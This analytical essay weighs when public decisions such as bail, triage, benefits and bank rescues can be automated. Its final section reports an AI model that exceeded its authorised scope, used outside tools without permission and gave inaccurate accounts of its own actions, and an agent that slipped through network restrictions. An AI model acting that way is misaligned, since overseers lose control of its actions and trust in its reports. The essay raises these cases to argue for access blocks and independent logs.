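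For due process, Coglianese and Lai rely on the test from *Mathews*, in which a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, and the cost to the government. Suppose a human check costs $60 per case and saves one person in ten from wrongly losing $2,000. It prevents an average loss of $200 per case, so it is worth keeping under the test. If a better program makes that mistake only once in a hundred cases, the check prevents an average loss of only $20, which no longer justifies its cost. Courts don't calculate this literally, but the example shows why Coglianese and Lai expect accurate systems to pass. They also suggest that due process might one day require an agency to use an algorithm.

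They also point out that human decision-making can be opaque, and that the law doesn't require officials to explain their decisions completely. An agency could probably meet its duty to give reasons by describing in general terms how its algorithm works and what data it uses.

This seems largely right as an account of American doctrine, and the MiDAS case fits it. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court let the claimants' due-process case proceed without relying on any rule that reserves fraud findings for people. But the *Mathews* test depends on the error rate, which Michigan learned only after it had accused tens of thousands of people. A rule that requires testing or human approval beforehand prevents harm that a lawsuit can only compensate years later.

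The argument about black boxes is weaker. The Houston teachers needed to know whether their own scores were correct, and a general description of the algorithm wouldn't have shown them that. A claimant can ask an official why she ignored a particular payslip, and an appeal body can judge whether the answer makes sense, even though officials can hide their motives too. Coglianese and Lai also concede that people will find it hard to prove unlawful discrimination from an algorithm's results alone, because courts usually look for intent or explicit reliance on race. This gives the public less protection, though it may make automation safer for the agency.

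### May a machine approve but not refuse?

Some institutions let software grant a request or pass it to a person, but never refuse it. Nowak adopts this rule for aid, on the grounds that wrongly granting a request wastes a trip, while wrongly refusing one deprives someone of aid. Canada's immigration department has used a similar rule for visitor visas since 2018. Its software can find that a routine application meets the eligibility requirements, but an officer makes every refusal. EU law on police and criminal-justice data partly follows this approach, since it limits automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person.

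Under the rule, officials spend their time on the cases where people are most likely to want reasons and a hearing. The rule also prevents selective labels from hiding the software's mistakes, because the office can see the outcome for everyone it approved.

It would have stopped Robodebt's false debts, because the program could only have flagged a discrepancy for an officer. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years, which would have taken officers 43 years at 20,000 a year. But the royal commission thought the files officers already reviewed each year probably contained most of the money worth recovering, so not reviewing the rest might not have cost much.

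The rule protects people less when there isn't enough to go round. If an agency has aid for 500 households and a program ranks 2,000, the household in place 1,500 gets nothing even though no machine has rejected it. The British liver score works in the same way. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone records to find poor households and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's alternative, choosing by area, would have missed 55% to 67%, so keeping the machine out would not have helped. (Nowak's own model has been trained only on invented people, so it offers no evidence about whether the rule works in practice.)

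Automated approval can also do harm. A bail algorithm that could release defendants but not detain them would still endanger the public when it made mistakes, and a program that wrongly licensed pilots would endanger their passengers. Officers may also become more suspicious of honest applicants if they see only the cases the software leaves behind, because a larger share of those should be refused. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are eligible and the program approves 700 of them. Officers then review the other 300, of whom 100 should be refused, so that share has risen from 10% to 33%.

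A court may not treat an automated approval as binding. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then asked for more interest. Most of the judges held that the office had not decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making that decision. An institution that automates approvals therefore needs a law that makes them binding.

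### What the public wants

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans in 2025 how acceptable human and automated decisions would be. Each person considered one of four situations. The figures below are the shares who found each kind of decision at least somewhat acceptable.

| Decision | Made by people | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
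| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants significantly preferred human decisions in every case except insurance. They valued people's ability to consider more than the numbers, make allowances for unusual lives and recognise that someone has changed. Many also complained about human prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas, and praised software for its speed and for treating everyone alike. Their objections to automation included biased data, a lack of accountability and the difficulty of appealing a result nobody can explain. In the prison scenario, members of minority groups were less willing than others to accept automation.

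The low support for human sentencing may come from the survey's description of it, in which a company's employees assessed the prisoner instead of a judge in open court. The result is therefore weak evidence about trust in judges. The sample also wasn't representative of the country, and no respondent's own mortgage or liberty was at stake.

Bosri and colleagues also asked half of the participants to choose between accuracy and equal treatment in the automated system. In the prison scenario, 80% chose the more accurate options even though these favoured one group moderately or strongly. But the survey's example of bias was favouritism towards brunettes, and people might have answered differently if it had mentioned race. Participants also weren't told how often the human or the software would be wrong, so the survey can't show how many more mistakes they would accept to have a human decide.

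## Which criteria separate the roles that can be automated from those that cannot?

An office that may lawfully automate a role still has to decide whether it should. Researchers have published several lists of criteria for this decision. The lists overlap considerably, but each works poorly for some public roles.

### Six criteria from financial regulation

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for financial authorities that are considering AI:

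- Data: whether the system has enough past cases to learn from, or whether they leave out facts that matter.
- Mutability: whether the rules stay fixed or the authority changes them in response to events.
- Objectives: whether the authority can give the system clear goals and check its actions against them.
- Authority: whether one official could make the decision, or whether it takes a committee or several institutions.
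- Responsibility: whether a particular person can be made to answer for any damage.
- Consequences: whether mistakes would be small, manageable or catastrophic.

They then rate seven kinds of task.

| Task | Data | Mutability | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | Single | Mostly clear | Small |
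| Everyday risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Moderate |
| Crime and terrorism | Limited | Very low | Mostly clear | Multiple | Moderate | Moderate |
| Attacks by other states | Limited | Full | Complex | Multiple, international | Moderate | Very severe |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly single | Mostly clear | Moderate |
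| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Full | Complex, conflicting | Multiple, international | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

Fraud checks are well suited to automation because the rules rarely change between decisions and mistakes are easy to correct. In a global crisis, governments often change or bypass the law to save the financial system, and only elected leaders have the legitimacy to do that. The people making these decisions also share confidential information and work out their goals as they talk, so nobody could have given a program those goals beforehand.

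A goal can sound clear and still leave out something everybody takes for granted. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat entered in a naval war game in the 1980s. It won by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories and finally told Lenat that he and his program weren't welcome.

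The ratings in the table are judgements, and there is no rule for combining them. Financial tasks rarely need one, because most of their ratings worsen together from the top of the table to the bottom. The ratings for other public roles follow this pattern less consistently.

### Other published criteria

According to Coglianese and Lai, an agency needs enough money and skilled staff, a precise goal, and plenty of relevant data that closely match the people it will decide about before it automates anything. If it has these, it should compare the system with the officials it would replace on how well each does the task, how each treats the people who use the service, and how each affects everyone else. A postal service might accept a few more misdirected letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but a safety regulator shouldn't accept more missed dangers on oil rigs to save money.

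The case for automating a role can depend on how well people perform it. Scarce data counts against AI on Danielsson and Uthemann's list, but they acknowledge that officials struggle with crises for the same reason. People may also act too slowly. VoxEU's *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* argues that supervisors need ways to intervene at machine speed. If trading programs could bring down a bank in minutes, ministers might make a wiser decision by meeting to discuss it, but they might make it too late.

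Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give a much more hostile list in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They object to systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They found 47 possible examples and examined eight important ones, including COMPAS and the American health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. Their seven objections include several familiar from bail and triage: proxy targets, unrepresentative data, weak predictions, unequal errors between groups, and people who game the system. They add that a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves.

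Wang and colleagues' remaining objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that some policy problems need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a forecast, since carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have never found a policy problem like that. Bail comes closer than most, because jailing someone until trial reliably stops him from missing court. But if the judge can also choose reminders, supervision or cash bail, she needs to know how each would affect this defendant. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a large group that includes Wang and all three of her coauthors, have since written about the same gap between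 prediction and intervention.

Wang and colleagues also imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk prediction. Crashes fall at first, but a teenager who is refused can't find out why, and families can't plan for when a child will be allowed to drive, as they could under the cruder age limit.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful. Their 2023 draft calls these systems "presumptively illegitimate", but the abstract of the journal version says instead that the approach fails on its own terms. The eight cases show that the flaws are real, but they can't show how common they are or whether officials do better.

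The newest list of criteria comes from *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by AI researchers at the bank Santander. The paper sets out a series of gates that a job must pass before they would recommend automating it, and scores four risks from 0 to 1.

| Gate | Needed to pass | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | At least 15% | A person keeps the job |
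| Loss of know-how that staff can't write down | Below 0.70 | A person keeps the job |
| Loss of resilience when systems fail | Below 0.70 | A person keeps the job |
| Regulatory exposure | Below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI acts, a person supervises |

In the protocol's invented examples, typing in invoices passes every gate, while reviewing major software designs fails because the reviewers' know-how would be lost. The protocol also gives a warning when software does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, because nobody may be able to take over. The warning is dropped if the law requires a person at one of the steps. That seems too lenient, since someone who signs off loans may not know how to do the work the software handles.

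The final average weights the four risks at 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15. A job that scores 0.71 for loss of know-how and 0 for the other three stays with a person, although its average is only 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.21. A job that scores 0.59 on all four risks passes, with an average of 0.59. Deciding whether one bad score should count for more than four middling ones is a value judgement.

One part of the scoring also seems to be reversed. A job gets a lower resilience risk score if it currently involves detecting new kinds of threat, although replacing a person who detects them would seem more dangerous. Changing this one answer from no to yes lowers the score by about 0.17, enough to take a job from 0.82 to below the limit. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that the weights and limits come from consensus within their laboratory and that they have no validation results yet.

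Across all four lists, the criteria about data and changing conditions have the best evidence. In 2017 the health-software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis. The company claimed that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the tool could tell which was which 76% to 83% of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues also describe a bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, built from 1.5 million cases. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool greatly overestimates how dangerous people there are.

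Nobody could test the criteria about authority, responsibility and acceptable harm this way, because they concern who should have power and what risks are worth taking. Some evidence, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, supports the worry about lost know-how, but no comparable evidence supports a limit of exactly 0.70.

### Seven roles compared

The next table rates seven public roles on the six criteria. It also shows whether the office learns how its decisions turned out and whether the person affected has a right to be heard. Danielsson and Uthemann supplied the bank rescue's ratings on the six criteria. The other ratings are original to this comparison, and several are open to dispute.

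| Role | Data | Mutability | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences | Outcomes known? | Right to be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine rate-setting | Limited | Partial | Clear goals, no set weights | Committee | Clear | Moderate | Late and hard to separate from other causes | No |
| Rescue of a large bank | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe | Only for the action taken | Can go to court |
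| Emergency triage | Ample | Low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Severe | Mostly, within days | No, but staff must question the patient |
| Screening read | Ample | Low | Clear | Single | Clear | Severe but rare | Mostly, within about two years | No |
| Bail | Ample but selective | Partial | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Severe | Only for people released | Yes |
| Sentence length | Ample | Partial | Conflicting | Single | Clear | Severe | Not for most aims | Yes |
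| Benefit eligibility | Ample | Low | Clear | Single | Often unclear | Severe | Only if someone checks | Yes |

The data for rate-setting count as limited because there are only eight scheduled decisions a year, even though central banks have thousands of statistics. A quarter-point mistake has moderate consequences because a committee can reverse it at its next meeting. A year of mistakes in the same direction, like the simulated committee's in 2022, would have severe consequences.

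Triage's objectives are only mostly clear, because the usual scale mixes how sick patients are with how much work they will need. Whether its consequences are moderate is debatable, because nurses can recheck waiting patients but a missed case of sepsis can kill within hours. Courts have plenty of data on the sentences judges imposed but almost none on what those sentences should have been.

The ratings for benefits are the most debatable. Danielsson and Uthemann call the consequences of fraud checks small, which makes sense for a bank that can pay a fine and hire a lawyer. An unemployed person wrongly billed A$6,000 may not be able to pay her rent. Responsibility is often unclear because policy staff, lawyers and programmers make the important choices, regardless of who is legally responsible.

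### Two cases that don't fit

Computers rank patients for donor organs in several countries, even though a mistake can kill someone and the consequences criterion therefore counts heavily against automating the decision. Few people want surgeons to go back to choosing among patients case by case. One reason is that somebody will go without an organ however the service chooses, so a more cautious method can't avoid the harm. Transplant services also publish the weights they use to rank patients, track those who wait as well as those who receive an organ, and often allow exceptions.

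The British liver score ranks people by predicted survival, which is very close to the practice Wang and colleagues condemn. It is also a good example of how an institution could meet the burden of proof they propose. They warn, though, that one proposed kidney score would give patients less reason to look after their kidneys, because people whose kidneys failed younger would be more likely to get a transplant. That incentive is probably weak, since kidney failure is a serious harm to accept for a better place on the waiting list.

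Benefit systems have the opposite problem. Robodebt was a compliance check and MiDAS was a fraud check, so both fall in the top row of Danielsson and Uthemann's table, where AI looks safest. Both had ample records, stable rules and a clear goal. Wang and colleagues describe a similar disaster in the Netherlands, where an algorithm introduced in 2013 led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned.

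Robodebt had plenty of data, but the data covered annual income, and the law required fortnightly income. An office therefore has to check whether its data measure what the law requires, as well as how many records it has. Wang and colleagues make much the same point about proxy targets, although their definition excludes Robodebt because it used fixed rules, not predictions.

### What can be traded off?

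The six criteria also treat harm as a matter of how bad one mistake is. The lasting harm from a faulty system is more like

errors per week × weeks until someone notices × harm per error × share of the harm that can't be repaired

The consequences criterion mainly covers the third term. Suppose officials decide 1,000 cases a week and get 5% wrong, while a program gets only 2% wrong. Over a year, the officials make 2,600 errors and the program makes 1,040. If a bad update then makes the program wrong in 30% of cases, each week before someone notices adds 280 errors. The program loses its whole advantage for the year after (2,600 − 1,040) / 280, or about five and a half weeks. Faults can last much longer than that, as Robodebt did when it ran for about four years.

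Officials also make mistakes of this size, but they seldom all start making the same one at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann see a danger of such shared errors when an authority uses a single AI system for every decision, and suggest that it may need to run several, though these may disagree. The risk of shared errors should be a separate criterion, as should how quickly the office would notice a fault.

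Reversibility should also be a criterion, because it determines how much lasting harm an error does when it is discovered late. An office can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but no one can give back the months a defendant spent in jail. Reversibility also depends partly on how the process is designed. If an office waits for an appeal before it collects a debt, an error in that debt does much less damage.

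Some conditions for full automation seem necessary however well a system meets the others. Someone with the proper authority must have set the goal and the value weights, and the data must measure what the decision is about. The office must be able to find errors, either from outcomes or by having people carefully re-decide a sample of cases. Someone must be able to stop the system, and anyone with a right to be heard must be heard before any irreversible harm. Accuracy can't make up for a missing condition, because without these conditions nobody could properly say that the model was accurate or that its decisions were legitimate.

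Other criteria allow trade-offs. An office with few records can use a simpler rule, and one whose rules change often can update its software more often. Grave consequences can be a reason to use a program if, for example, nurses miss 34 of every 100 critically ill patients and the program would miss 25 without raising more false alarms. An institution can also partly arrange authority and responsibility, for instance by having a committee adopt a rule and naming the official who answers for it.

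### Splitting a role

Few of the seven roles meet every condition, but parts of the others might. Bail is a useful example because data are plentiful, the consequences are severe and defendants have a right to a hearing. Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants a month and, for simplicity, considers only the risk of missed court dates.

The legislature first counts a wrongful detention as three times as bad as a wrongful release, as in the earlier bail example, so the threshold for detention is 75%. It also lists the cases that always go to a judge, such as charges of serious violence, threats to a particular person, a disputed criminal record, or a file unlike any in the training data. The list has to be specific, because if a prosecutor could demand a hearing without giving a reason, the exceptions could soon cover everybody.

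Suppose 150 of 1,000 defendants fall under an exception. The algorithm estimates the risk for the other 850 and finds that 800 are below the threshold. It releases them at once and sends each a reminder of the court date. The remaining 50 go to a judge, because the algorithm can't detain anyone.

| Route | Defendants | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Named exception | 150 | Judge, after a hearing |
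| Estimated risk below 75% | 800 | Algorithm, release only |
| Estimated risk 75% or more | 50 | Judge, after a hearing |

Judges now hold 200 hearings instead of 1,000. If hearings used to take five minutes each, they can now take 25 without using more court time, and that is long enough for a defendant to explain himself.

The county also needs an audit that can suspend the system. Suppose the average estimated risk among the 800 is 15%, so the court expects 120 missed dates. Chance alone would typically move that number by √(800 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 10. The county could suspend automatic release whenever more than 150 people miss court, which exceeds the expected number by three times the usual variation. If the risk estimates were accurate, this would almost never happen by chance. If the true risk had risen to 20%, the expected number would be 160, and the count would pass 150 in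 about four months out of five.

The audit can work because the court sees the outcome for everyone the algorithm releases. But it is slow, because the court learns who failed to appear only on their court dates, and by then the algorithm has released more people. The audit also can't show whether the judges detained the right people among the other 200. An auditor who doesn't answer to the software's supplier should have the power to suspend the algorithm, and the court should practise going back to 1,000 short hearings.

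This design leaves some risks with the public. A defendant with a 70% chance of missing court is released automatically under the legislature's weights. If voters find that unacceptable, they can press for different weights, which they can't easily do when each judge applies her own unstated weights. The legislature would also need to set a much larger weight for violent crime, because releasing one dangerous person matters far more than a missed court date.

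### When the software is a general-purpose agent

The bail algorithm can only release people, because it isn't connected to anything else. An AI agent built on a language model may be able to search databases, send messages and run other programs. To be given a decision role, such an agent would also have to stay reliably within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and tools the office has allowed.

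OpenAI ran into this problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

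The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while getting it to push through obstacles. A benefits office would face the same difficulty, because an agent that persists until it has settled a claim is useful but might open a medical file it has no authority to read.

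A new version of a model isn't necessarily better at staying within scope. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's successor was worse than Astra. The news reports give no failure rates, so it isn't clear how much worse. An office would therefore have to test each new version before using it, even if the old one had worked well for years.

The failure rate per action also has to be very low, because an agent takes many actions in each case. If an agent stays within scope in 99.9% of its actions and takes 50 actions per case, it has about a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of completing a case without overstepping, assuming the failures are independent. In an office with 1,000 cases a week, it would exceed its authority in about 49 of them.

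The office can reduce this risk by blocking access to everything the role doesn't need and by keeping its own log of what the agent does, since the agent's account may be wrong. But blocks can fail. Digital Trends reports that another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. An office that only needs to rank patients or apply a threshold can avoid most of this risk by using a program that can't do anything else.
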